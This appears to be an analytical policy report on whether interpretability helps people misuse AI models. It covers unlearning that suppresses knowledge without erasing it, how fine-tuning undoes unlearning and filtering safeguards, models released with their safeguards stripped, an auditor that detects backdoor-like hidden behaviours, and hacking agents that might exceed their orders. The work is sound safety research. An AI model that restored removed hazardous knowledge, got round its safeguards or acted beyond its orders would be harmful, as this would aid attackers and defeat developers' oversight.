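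None of this makes it easier for someone to build a more skilled model for misuse. The method requires the finished reasoning model, both to find the patterns and to decide when to apply them. Anyone who can run the two models together can run the reasoning model alone, with less compute and usually better results. The experiment helps explain what training did but doesn't replace it. It also covers only mathematics, and hacking relies more on specific knowledge of software, which steering can't add.

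A misuser would benefit if the patterns and a rule for applying them carried over from one subject to another, or to models not yet trained to reason. Even then, ordinary methods that take little effort would be an alternative. Venhoff and colleagues cite earlier work in which very little fine-tuning recovered 73–90% of a reasoning model's performance, and another result in which a single well-chosen example markedly improved a model's reasoning. If a model already has a skill that is easy to bring out, interpretability is only one of several easy ways to do so.

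### Why ordinary training may be enough

The strongest alternative to all these methods is ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. It produced the reasoning models that Venhoff and colleagues tried to imitate, including the one that scored 95.8% on the harder problems, and it doesn't require finding features or labelling neurons. A program can also easily check hacking exercises, so a group with enough computing power and practice tasks could train a model on them without knowing how it works inside.

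Ordinary training methods can teach a model a skill as well as elicit one it already has. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, researchers fine-tuned a language model to predict the best chess move and then used reinforcement learning. This produced the strongest play, but the model's written reasoning did not always match the move it made. Training on sequences of several moves produced similarly strong play with more faithful reasoning, a difference that would matter to a safety researcher but not to someone who only wanted to win.

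Ordinary training has limits too. Wallace and colleagues used well-tested methods on easily checked tasks but barely improved gpt-oss at hacking. The likely reasons are that the 264 exercises were too few and too narrow, and that the model had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning. If practice tasks have to be plentiful and neither too easy nor too hard, a small group may run out of suitable ones before it runs out of money. A method that got more from each task would then be useful, and Goodfire hopes to provide one.

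Some AI researchers suspect that this hope is misplaced because of the "bitter lesson" that, over the long run, general methods that use more computing power have beaten methods built on human insight. Goodfire replies that it wants to use additional computing power to decide what a model should learn from each example, not write human ideas into models by hand. It expects this approach to get more out of the same training.

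Some evidence besides the 90-fold saving on rewards supports that view. In the August interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Balsam described results from Silico, Goodfire's research service. One user's training run had collapsed, and the model began every answer with the same word. Editing the weights restored the variety without a new run. At a one-day internal event, Goodfire staff removed half of some models' weights without reducing performance, which could make those models cheaper to run. Goodfire's researchers have also found that removing weights used for memorising facts can improve a model's performance on some reasoning tasks.

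The last of these is a gain in skill, but a limited one. Hacking depends on remembering many facts about software, so a model that reasoned better after losing some of them might still be a worse hacker. Rescuing the run saved computing, though perhaps no more than going back to an earlier copy of the model would have. Balsam was also promoting a product in that interview, and gave few figures for comparing the results with those of ordinary methods.

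A fair test would give two teams the same base model and budget, and ask them to teach it a harmless skill it almost never shows, such as playing a board game with unfamiliar rules. One team would use ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other would add interpretability tools, paying for their development from its budget. If the second team reached the same standard for a tenth of the money, there would be good reason to think that interpretability can make teaching cheaper. Prasad and colleagues have come closest to this test, but they compared the cost of rewards, not of whole training runs, and their trained model improved at one task by 10%. For hacking, the best-supported saving comes from avoiding wasted runs, which helps most if a group already has the data, computers and expertise for ordinary training.

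## Whether dangerous knowledge can be removed for good

Even a skilled model may be of limited use to someone who wants to misuse it if its developer removed dangerous facts from it before publishing the weights. Interpretability can help recover those facts only if later training hid them but left them in the weights.

### Hiding knowledge and never having it

A developer can try to remove dangerous knowledge by filtering the data before training or by unlearning afterwards. Unlearning is much cheaper, because a developer who finds a problem in a finished model doesn't have to train a new one.

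The simplest kind of unlearning, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse. Let *L* be the model's error in predicting a text, ∇*L* the direction of change in the weights that increases this error fastest, and *η* a number that scales each adjustment. Ordinary training changes the weights by −*η*∇*L* to reduce the error. Gradient ascent changes them by +*η*∇*L* on text that the model should forget, so that it predicts that text less well. Another common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal activity on dangerous text towards a random pattern while trying to preserve its activity on other text.

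A model can fail questions about a subject and still hold the knowledge needed to answer them. If a developer wanted a model to forget Paris, unlearning might weaken the parts of the model that store facts about the city, or it might leave those parts intact and add something that blocks the facts from reaching the answer. The model would do badly in a quiz on Paris either way. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that unlearning is easy to undo because models learn to suppress the knowledge without losing it.

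A low test score doesn't always show whether a model lacks knowledge or is suppressing it. A model that lacks the knowledge would guess and get about 25% on questions with four options, and a model that suppresses what it knows might get the same score. A score of 5% would be evidence of knowledge, because a model has to recognise the right answers to avoid them so consistently.

Tamper resistance is how much further training a safeguard withstands before it fails. Researchers measure it in steps (each step adjusts the weights once), in tokens of training text or in computing time. The result also depends on what they count as failure, so two studies can give very different figures for similar safeguards.

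### What 23 unlearned models still knew

Researchers often test unlearning with WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. According to *Don’t Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), the benchmark has 3,668 four-option questions, and a model's score is used as a proxy for its harmful knowledge. It comes with texts on biology and cybersecurity, some for a model to forget and some for it to retain.

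In the second part of their neuron study, Shone and Dunlap examined public models whose makers had tried to remove cybersecurity knowledge. The study covered 23 unlearned models and 1,987 questions, according to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). The usual test asks for the letter of the right answer, and some of the models scored close to 25% on it, about what guessing would give. Shone and Dunlap also compared the probabilities each model gave to the wording of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still came first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning. Such a model might be unable to say whether Paris was option A, B, C or D, yet still rate "Paris" as the most likely answer when asked for the capital of France.

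Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge. With gradient ascent and several related methods, including TAR, which is meant to resist tampering, the model seems to compute the answer partway through its layers and suppress it just before the output. Other methods create something like a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular kind of input. When the model is given text about cybersecurity, its calculations go wrong and it produces wrong answers. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test work this way.

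The count of 14 may be too low. If text about security disrupts the whole calculation, the model will do badly on both tests even if the facts are still in its weights. On the other hand, some right answers may come from test-taking tricks. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer would score 46% on the biology part of WMDP. If the cybersecurity part has similar flaws, a model could rank some right answers first without knowing much about hacking.

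Backdoors of this kind also make models less useful to honest users. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), reports that unlearned models give worse answers to harmless questions that contain words from the forgotten texts. A network administrator protecting a server uses much the same vocabulary as someone trying to break into it. WMDP can miss this damage. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) points out that the benchmark checks for side effects with a broad test of general knowledge, which has few questions about computer security or microbiology.

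Studies outside interpretability also suggest that models can retain knowledge that seems to have been removed. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues describe a Microsoft study in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026). Models in the study seemed to have forgotten information according to standard tests but revealed it when researchers asked differently. The highest rate at which this worked was 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). In a 2024 experiment by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger, retraining restored accuracy to 88% of its original level on facts that the retraining had not covered. The models could not have learned those facts from the retraining, so they must still have been in the weights.

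### A warning to developers and a hint to misusers

Shone and Dunlap's result is a useful warning for developers about to publish a model, because a score near 25% would have suggested that some of these models were safe to release. A developer who discovers the problem before publication can still choose a stronger safeguard or keep the weights private, but can do neither afterwards.

A misuser learns from the same result that it may be worth trying to recover the removed knowledge from an unlearned model. This information is of almost no use for the 23 models in the study, because they are altered copies of open-weight models and anyone who wants the missing knowledge can usually download the original.

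An interpretability-based way to undo unlearning would help a misuser more if a developer published a powerful model only in its unlearned form. Even then, it would save the misuser no more than the effort the easiest existing method takes. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* cites an evaluation that found unlearning about as fragile as ordinary safety training, so the saving would be small.

Interpretability could help an attacker a great deal if a safeguard hid knowledge well enough to withstand extensive further training but still left it in the weights. An attacker who could see how the safeguard worked might avoid months of failed attempts. This possibility becomes more important as developers make unlearning more resistant to retraining, and so does checking whether the knowledge is actually gone.

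### How long unlearning lasts

So far, further training can quickly undo unlearning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers often report that their own safeguards survive thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other teams try to break them, even the best methods last only several hundred training steps. Methods that withstand more usually reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

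One explanation for why removed knowledge returns is that some methods leave the model at a setting of its weights where the error is low but rises steeply nearby. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports that a popular method does this, so even a small change to the weights brings the knowledge back. Some newer methods aim for settings where the error stays low over a wider range, so the same small change makes little difference. Others try to remove the knowledge itself rather than add something that suppresses it. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* reports that its method of this type survives retraining better than earlier ones, with almost no loss of general ability. Outside testers have often broken such safeguards, so it would be unwise to rely on this method before another team has tried to break it.

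Even making safeguards much harder to remove might not stop anyone. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps of further training may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Removing a safeguard that withstands ten times as many steps would then cost an attacker hundreds of dollars, which is little compared with the other costs of a serious attack.

### Models that never learned it

*Deep Ignorance* is the main test of the alternative, which is to leave the knowledge out from the start. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and tried to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons. The first filter searched every document for words from a list that another model had compiled from biology papers. About 92% of the documents passed. The stricter version of the filtering discarded all the rest. In the milder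 version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final phase of training and restored those it classed as harmless, which reduced the share removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the hardest form of the biology test, which did not let them compare the answer options. The researchers saw no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. They then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, for up to 10,000 steps. Filtering withstood this further training more than ten times as long as the best methods applied after a model's initial training.

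One of those was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity when it processes harmful text. It did slightly better than filtering on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but it wore off quickly with further training, even when that training had nothing to do with biology. A company that adapted the model to its own documents might therefore weaken the safeguard by accident, which was not a problem with filtering.

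Ten thousand steps is still a modest attack. It took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost $136 at $4 per chip per hour, and used only about 1/1,800 as much text as the model's original training. Filtering clearly withstands an attacker with that budget better than unlearning does, but the experiment doesn't show what $10,000 would achieve. The attacker would also have to find suitable text, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

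A filtered model can also use knowledge that someone supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the relevant summary. Circuit breaking made it harder for the models to use the summaries, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. However, no combination withstood both further training and supplied documents.

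The researchers reply that someone who can find the right document could read it without a model, so the model may add little. This is a fair point about simple facts, but a model that can read a technical paper could help someone understand or apply it. Casper and colleagues also suggest that a model that knows nothing about a subject may be bad at searching for information on it, because human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their own field. They knew of no test of this in large models.

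Filtering is also easy to get wrong. Casper and colleagues report that it did not work for OpenAI's gpt-oss, and that developers rarely publish enough detail to show why such attempts fail. The researchers think filtering works best when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, and less well for niche topics or for tendencies such as rudeness.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology. They had another model rewrite the dangerous texts with errors and mixed the results into the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and further training on the false texts often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

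### Tests in 2026

Several groups tested filtering again in 2026, though on smaller models. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. In some models they also added suppression: after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed text. They then counted how much medical text each model had to read before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The results are in millions of tokens:

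| Weights | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression during training made the attacker's job 20 times longer, while RMU after training lengthened it by only about half. The harm to other knowledge was small. Biology, the most closely related subject, was affected most, but filtering alone had caused about three quarters of that loss.

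The figures for filtering alone are much less encouraging than those in *Deep Ignorance*. The largest model caught up after 100,000 tokens with filtering, about the length of a novel, and after about 20 novels' worth of text with suppression, which is still only a ten-thousandth of its original training text. Much of the difference between the two studies is probably because they measured different things. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether models could answer questions about specific facts. A model may get better at predicting medical papers partly by picking up their style and vocabulary, which should take much less text than learning their content.

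A finer filter can remove single words or phrases and keep the rest of a document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that filtering is safer than anything developers can do after training, and that putting the knowledge back would be fairly efficient for a developer but quite expensive for an attacker. When Glarou and Jaggi tried such a filter on their largest model, the model needed 230,000 tokens to catch up, which is more than twice as many as with ordinary filtering but not a serious expense.

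It is also uncertain whether filtering will work better in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the work on finer filters, larger models lost more of the filtered subject than smaller ones, in tests of models with up to 1.8 billion weights. But Glarou and Jaggi found that larger filtered models did not need more text to catch up. A larger model may have more to relearn but also relearn it faster. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, so all these results come from models much smaller than the ones that matter most.

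### Whether interpretability can build stronger safeguards

If researchers knew where a model stored a dangerous fact, they might be able to delete it and leave everything else intact. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on harmless or mild concepts such as Harry Potter, using sparse autoencoders to find the features for a concept and then editing the weights to remove them. The edits were more precise and harder to undo than those of earlier methods. Success depended on finding features that clearly matched the concept, so better interpretability tools should lead to better erasure.

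The edit changes the weights, so it stays in the model when someone downloads it. Steering would not give the same protection, because a person running their own copy could leave it out.

Facts are rarely stored in one place, which makes clean deletion difficult. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, Shone and Dunlap had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to make a model get the fact wrong, according to 凤凰网. When they targeted the fact that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model instead named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American author. It had evidently kept enough related knowledge to make a plausible guess. A model that had lost one step of a dangerous procedure might likewise guess the missing step correctly.

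Developers could avoid the search by deciding in advance where the knowledge will go. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to control which parts of a network learn from each piece of training data. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) built on this with a method called GRAM, which adds a small module to each layer for every sensitive subject. When the model trained on virology text, for example, the virology modules always learned from it, while the rest of the model learned from it only some of the time or not at all. Deleting those modules after training removed most of the model's virology knowledge.

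Roland and colleagues scored the result by comparing it with an ordinary model trained on everything:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to predict the subject equally well ÷ its full training

A ratio of 1 means nothing is missing, and a ratio of 0.5 means the model predicts text on that subject only as well as an ordinary model halfway through its training. They tried GRAM first on children's stories and then on a model with 800 million weights, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering, and the missing knowledge was harder to restore than after unlearning. This held for models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, and the gap between models with and without a module grew with model size.

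GRAM has two practical advantages over filtering. First, a developer can train one model, keep the full version for trusted users and publish a version without the dangerous modules. With four subjects, one training run yields 16 possible versions. Second, GRAM removed knowledge much better than filtering when only some of the sensitive text was labelled, which is likely in practice because nobody can check every document on the internet.

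But the test of tamper resistance was mild, because the attacker had only about half a million tokens to train on. Roland and colleagues expect that a more determined attacker could partly restore the knowledge, as with filtering. Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that the results are preliminary and that it has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and may never do so.

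GRAM also differs from the usual kind of interpretability because it creates a structure that people understand from the start, rather than explaining an existing model. The published version lacks the modules, so even an attacker with excellent interpretability tools would find no hidden module, although some of the knowledge may have leaked into the rest of the model.

Interpretability may be most useful for checking whether other safeguards have worked. Shone and Dunlap also gave an AI auditor 68 small add-ons for language models, 58 of which had been secretly given an unusual behaviour, such as believing a false fact. 凤凰网 reports that the auditor identified the behaviour 40% of the time when it could see only the model's answers, 61% when it could also see the largest changes to the model, and 75% when it had neuron readings as well. A developer could use similar readings to look for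 suppressed knowledge before publishing a model. The auditor still failed 25% of the time, so the readings would not prove that a model is safe, but they would be better than a multiple-choice test.

### Why hacking is hard to filter out

Filtering works best when a subject is self-contained, which the children's story topic "a deadline or time limit" was not. A model that had never seen a story labelled with that topic still had a compute ratio of 0.65, and GRAM reduced the ratio only to 0.61. Stories on other topics use most of the same words and situations, so the model had learned much of what it needed from them.

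In hacking, too, the same knowledge can serve both attackers and defenders. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) pairs offensive abilities with defensive ones: writing malicious software with writing security tools, researching a target with monitoring threats, and avoiding detection with detecting intruders. An article about a common programming error can help one reader exploit it and another fix it. If a developer removed all such articles from its training data, its model might write less secure software, which would give attackers more to exploit.

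*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) shows this difficulty in practice. Its method marks dangerous passages in the training text so that a model learns to treat them differently without losing the knowledge around them. For biology, ordinary encyclopedia text was enough to preserve the model's other abilities. For cybersecurity, the researchers had to add 4,173 documents about security, because harmless security knowledge is so close to the dangerous kind that the model would otherwise have tended to refuse legitimate questions. Only 849 documents in the collection contained marked passages.

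GRAM's results on cybersecurity don't show whether it can remove a model's ability to hack. The security texts were academic papers, and Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicted more such papers. Someone can be unfamiliar with academic papers on computer security and still be good at breaking into computers. Anthropic itself warns that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that neither filtering nor GRAM can separate them. For this reason, Casper and colleagues list whether offensive hacking can be separated from defensive security as an open question.

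Much of what makes a model good at hacking is also skill rather than knowledge. A model trained without any texts about Paris would not know the city's streets, but it could still use a map of them if it had learned to read maps from texts about London. Similarly, a model learns from ordinary programming to read error messages, keep track of a long plan and try again after a failure. Developers strengthen these skills with further training because customers pay for them. No filter could remove them without making the model much less useful.

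Knowledge about hacking is also easy to get from outside the model. People constantly publish new software flaws, so any model that attacks up-to-date systems has to read about flaws that its training data could not have included. A model that programs well and can search the web could do this even if its developer had filtered every older text on hacking out of the training data. Filtering might still slow an attacker who wanted the model to work without the web, or to recognise a weakness without being told where to look. But an attacker who can give the model the right documents has less need to use interpretability, or any other method, to recover what the developer removed.

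## Which actors and domains would gain most

A cheaper way to improve a model increases the danger only if it reaches people who want to do harm and would otherwise fail. Whether it helps them depends on what they lack, which may be money, expertise, computing power, a strong model, or something no model can supply.

### Distance to harm

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares an attack to climbing a ladder to reach a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The rungs are the money, skills, materials and contacts the actor can use to get there. A state or an expert starts with many rungs in place and a novice with few. AI adds some rungs, and the actor has to find the rest elsewhere, so the same model might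 bring one actor to the gate and leave another far below it.

The comparison is a way of organising the question, and no measurements lie behind its charts. The height of a gate stands for difficulty, not for the damage done on the other side. A ladder also makes resources look more interchangeable than they are, since someone with good instructions and no laboratory can't make up for the laboratory with better instructions. But the question Musheno wants safety testers to ask of a model, which bottleneck it removes and for whom, works equally well for an interpretability tool:

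| Actor | Usually has | Usually lacks | What interpretability might add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | A computer and free models | Expertise, money, computing power | Almost nothing, unless someone else uses it and shares the result |
| Criminal group | Expertise, some money, a way to profit | Research staff, reliable access to the strongest models | A cheaper way to adapt a model to its methods |
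| Smaller state programme | Money, protection from arrest | Experienced hackers, knowledge of secret software flaws | A way to get more from a limited training budget |
| Leading state programme | All four | Very little | Small savings |

### Novices depend on what others share

A novice is unlikely to train a sparse autoencoder, but can download a model that an expert has altered. In late September 2026, the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism found more than 29,000 Hugging Face repositories advertising uncensored or unprotected models, according to The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026). This is over four times the July count, but the number of such models may not have quadrupled, because the non-profit probably searched more broadly in September.

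One altered version of Llama 3.1 8B scored about 3 out of 100 on the organisation's safety test, compared with 97 for the original. The altered model refuses far less often, but it is still a small model from 2024, and a novice may be unable to tell which parts of its advice are wrong.

In biology, the evidence that AI helps non-experts is stronger for written plans than for laboratory work. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology procedure, compared with people who had only the internet. The difference in success rates would be smaller. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 34% of the AI group would have, which is 3.4 times the success rate. In a separate trial, 153 participants attempted laboratory work in several stages, and access to AI made no significant difference to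 whether they completed it. This trial is better evidence about practical work than the planning study, but it used models from mid-2025, so it can't rule out an effect from newer ones.

Novices could gain from interpretability if it helped someone build a model that could guide them through practical work, and that person then published it. They would not need to understand the method, and one expert could supply thousands of them. Interpretability would therefore have to save meaningful effort for the person who alters the model, who may be a hobbyist with no wish to harm anyone.

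The stakes would be highest in fields where few people have both the ability and the wish to do harm. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) discusses the argument that few people both know how to make weapons and want to use them. If so, a model that passed on that knowledge could create new attackers. The argument is weaker for cybercrime, where a whole industry already has both the knowledge and the intent.

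### Criminal groups have cheaper options

Joshua Saxe, who set up the team that tested the hacking abilities of Meta's most advanced models, described the cybercrime industry in a 2026 ChinaTalk interview. Some groups write malicious software, others break into networks and sell the access, and others buy both and demand ransoms. The best of these groups are nearly as skilled as state hackers. Saxe estimated that cybercrime causes between $500 billion and $1 trillion in damage a year.

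This division of labour makes the cost of training a model less important. Suppose, hypothetically, that a group spends $50,000 adapting a model to ransomware attacks and sells the result to 100 others. Each buyer's share of that cost is $500, so an interpretability tool that made the training free would save each buyer at most $500. The tool would matter more if it let the seller build something that ordinary training could not produce.

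Saxe doesn't think a lack of computing power will limit criminals for long. A machine that fits in a bedroom can already run a model with a trillion weights, and smaller models keep improving. Such a machine still can't run the very largest models. At half a byte per weight, a trillion weights need 500 gigabytes of memory, and Kimi K3.1 Pro would need roughly three times as much. A group that can't run it could rent machines or wait for a smaller model of similar ability.

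A group with a weak model can also improve the software around it, which doesn't require looking inside the model. The consulting firm Booz Allen ranked 18 models by hacking ability, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with a score of 13. When the firm connected the same model to software that gave it hacking tools and kept it on task, it rivalled Claude Mythos, which had scored 67 points more, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Sonnet 5 is closed, and the firm did not test Chinese or open-weight models with similarly optimised software, so the gain might be smaller for them. Still, a criminal would probably try this before hiring an interpretability researcher. A group could also wait for better open-weight models, since AISI found the leading ones only four to seven months behind closed models in hacking.

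Many criminals may not need an AI that is better at hacking, because the most common way into a network, according to Saxe, is to trick people, for instance with fake emails. AI already helps criminals translate and word these messages, but the extra damage so far seems small, because messages in bad English already fooled many people. Saxe warned against taking much comfort from this. Gangs are businesses that adopt new technology at their own pace, and Saxe saw no reason to expect a gang in Belarus to adopt it faster than Deloitte.

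Saxe's rough guess is that criminals might become three times as productive at breaking into networks, as programmers perhaps have with coding agents. Policymakers should plan as though no change, a modest worsening and a dramatic worsening each had a one-in-three chance. These figures are meant for planning and aren't based on data about gangs. Saxe wants to found an organisation to track such risks because nobody can directly observe how gangs use AI.

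### States can afford ordinary training

Saxe expects national militaries to train open-weight models for hacking. A large government programme might spend $100 million or $1 billion building practice networks that imitate power stations and other infrastructure, and training a model like Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 on them. Whether such a model would work in a war is unknown. Russia's attack on Ukraine's electricity grid, as Saxe recalled it, cut power to a couple of hundred thousand people for about four hours, until the operators switched to manual control.

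This plan uses ordinary reinforcement learning. It doesn't need interpretability, which Saxe never mentioned as part of it. When OpenAI tried this kind of training on gpt-oss, the model barely improved at hacking, but a state could build far more exercises than OpenAI used and pay for a hundred times as much training.

The savings would also be small for the richest states. Saxe put US investment in cyber warfare at more than $10 billion. If training a model cost $100 million, an interpretability method that made training free would save at most 1% of that investment. Leading programmes may gain little even from the finished model, because their best-known operations took perhaps a few dozen people, and Saxe was unsure whether a labour shortage was holding them back.

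Saxe thought that second- and third-rank programmes might benefit more. They lack skilled operators, who take years to train, and agents could do some of the work instead. A cheaper method could also decide whether these states can afford to train a model for hacking. But nothing published shows that interpretability makes such training much cheaper, and the state would need people who could use the method. It could instead download a model that was already good enough, or buy one from a contractor or an ally.

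Even a rich military might want interpretability to give it confidence that a hacking agent will stay within its orders. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, worried that a spy agency's AI agents might go further than intended and disrupt global shipping. Saxe was much more worried about deliberate attacks, but noted that a swarm of agents loses its value if a human has to approve every target. Commanders might be more willing to use such agents if a tool gave them good reason to trust the agents. That would be a form of uplift even if the agents became no more skilled, though the tool would also make accidents less likely.

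### Four properties of a domain

The same actor may gain from interpretability in one domain and not in another. Four properties account for much of the difference.

Interpretability would help more in domains where checking success takes an expert or a laboratory, because a signal from inside the model would be easier to obtain. It adds less where a program can check success, since ordinary reinforcement learning already works there.

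Public training data has a similar effect, because an actor who can collect suitable text or exercises can simply train the model on them. If the necessary know-how is secret, or nobody wrote it down, interpretability can bring out only what the model has learned some other way.

The need for physical work limits what any improvement to a model can achieve, because somebody still has to obtain and handle materials. A developer can leave out a harmful skill only if it separates easily enough from useful ones. An attacker may then have something to restore, whereas a skill that can't be separated stays in the published model and doesn't need restoring.

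The entries below are broad judgements, and those for chemistry rest on the least evidence.

| | Cyber offence | Biology | Chemistry | Terrorist planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a program check success? | Usually | Rarely | Rarely | No |
| Is training data public? | Largely | The literature is, but much practical skill is not | As for biology | Largely |
| How much physical work remains? | Little | A great deal | A great deal | A great deal |
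| Is the harmful skill separable? | Hardly | Partly | Partly | Hardly |

Cyber offence is therefore the domain where a better model helps an attacker most directly, but also where ordinary training is the strongest alternative to interpretability. Interpretability could still help, but only with abilities that are hard to practise on a simulated network. Saxe said that models can now carry out a whole attack but not stealthily.

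In chemistry, CSIS reports that leading models had beaten experts on a variety of written tests by 2025, but that the need for materials and laboratories still limits people, as it does in biology. Interpretability can add little to the answers of a model that already handles such questions well, and it can't supply the materials.

### Biology and models of genomes

Biologists use genome models as well as language models. Genome models are trained on DNA instead of human writing and learn to predict the next letter of the genetic code. They can then score existing sequences or generate new ones.

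According to CSIS, researchers reported in August 2026 that they had used such models to design thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked, which is impressive for whole genomes written by a model. But the work required specially trained models, filtering software, custom-made DNA, a laboratory and experts. CSIS concludes that the advance gives little to a novice or a rogue AI agent, but may give more to a well-equipped laboratory or an insider with technical training.

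Interpretability has had some success with these models. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a non-profit, released the open-weight genome model Evo 2. Its researchers worked with Goodfire to train a sparse autoencoder on the model's activity. Although Evo 2 had learned without any labels, some features marked where the protein-coding parts of genes begin and end, others corresponded to shapes that proteins fold into, and one identified viral DNA in bacterial genomes.

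A genome model may have learned regularities that no biologist has described, and interpretability might be the only way to extract them in a form people can use. Most language models differ because their information about biology comes mostly from human writing, so someone could in principle look it up. Extracting these undescribed regularities would be a real contribution to medicine, but it could also give a skilled attacker knowledge that has never been published. So far, though, researchers have recognised features mainly by matching them to known biology. Finding a feature is also far from enough to design something with it, because the design has to work in a living cell.

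Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data, so the model performed poorly on them. Later tests suggest that this kind of safeguard gives only partial protection once the weights are public. Interpretability was not needed to show this, and further training was likewise enough to weaken filtering in language models. A state laboratory would have the staff to exploit this weakness, but it has other ways of getting what it wants. Its orders for custom DNA may also have to pass a supplier's screening, which works the same way regardless of how the customer obtained the design.

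### Terrorist planning is mostly a matter of willingness

Models have long been able to help plan an attack, because planning one takes much the same skills as planning any other event. Tech Against Terrorism built its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark to test whether models would provide that help. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) describes the first version, in which the organisation put almost 2,500 requests to 27 models and judged whether each response gave an attacker more than a web search easily would. About a third of the responses did. The models refused outright 57% of the time, and in another 15% of cases they began with a refusal and then answered anyway. Two models with their safeguards removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

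The organisation calls these results a minimum, because it asked single questions in English and covered only 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse it had listed. A user who asked follow-up questions might get more help. But an attack takes much more than a useful answer, and nobody in the study tried to act on the advice.

A larger edition followed in October, testing more than 130 models with hundreds of requests, and three in five models failed. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a model fails if it scores below 90 out of 100 or gives even one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. That rule is sensible for a safeguard but a poor measure of how much help a model gives. A model with an independent 1% chance of giving such an answer to each of 100 questions would have a 63% chance of failing, and if it did, it would count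 the same in the headline figure as a model that always helped.

Would-be terrorists may not need an open-weight model. According to Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, reported in November that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for attacks when its investigators asked. Juelich also interviewed former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram, who said that they had started using AI years earlier. Their accounts show that a violent group found AI useful, but they don't show how many attacks would have failed without it.

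The evidence of actual use is mixed. Tech Against Terrorism lists more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted with terrorism, extremism or mass violence, linked to more than 70 deaths. Those deaths might have happened without AI. The October study found no sign of terrorist or extremist groups using the models it tested, apart from one extremist chatbot. This is weak reassurance, because a group running a model on its own computer would leave few signs.

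Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, argue that terrorists have tended to choose technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt over anything sophisticated. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* likewise expects AI's effect to build gradually, with groups relying on commercial and open tools. A ready-made model without safeguards is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, unlike an interpretability laboratory. Such models are already free, so better interpretability would add very little for terrorists.

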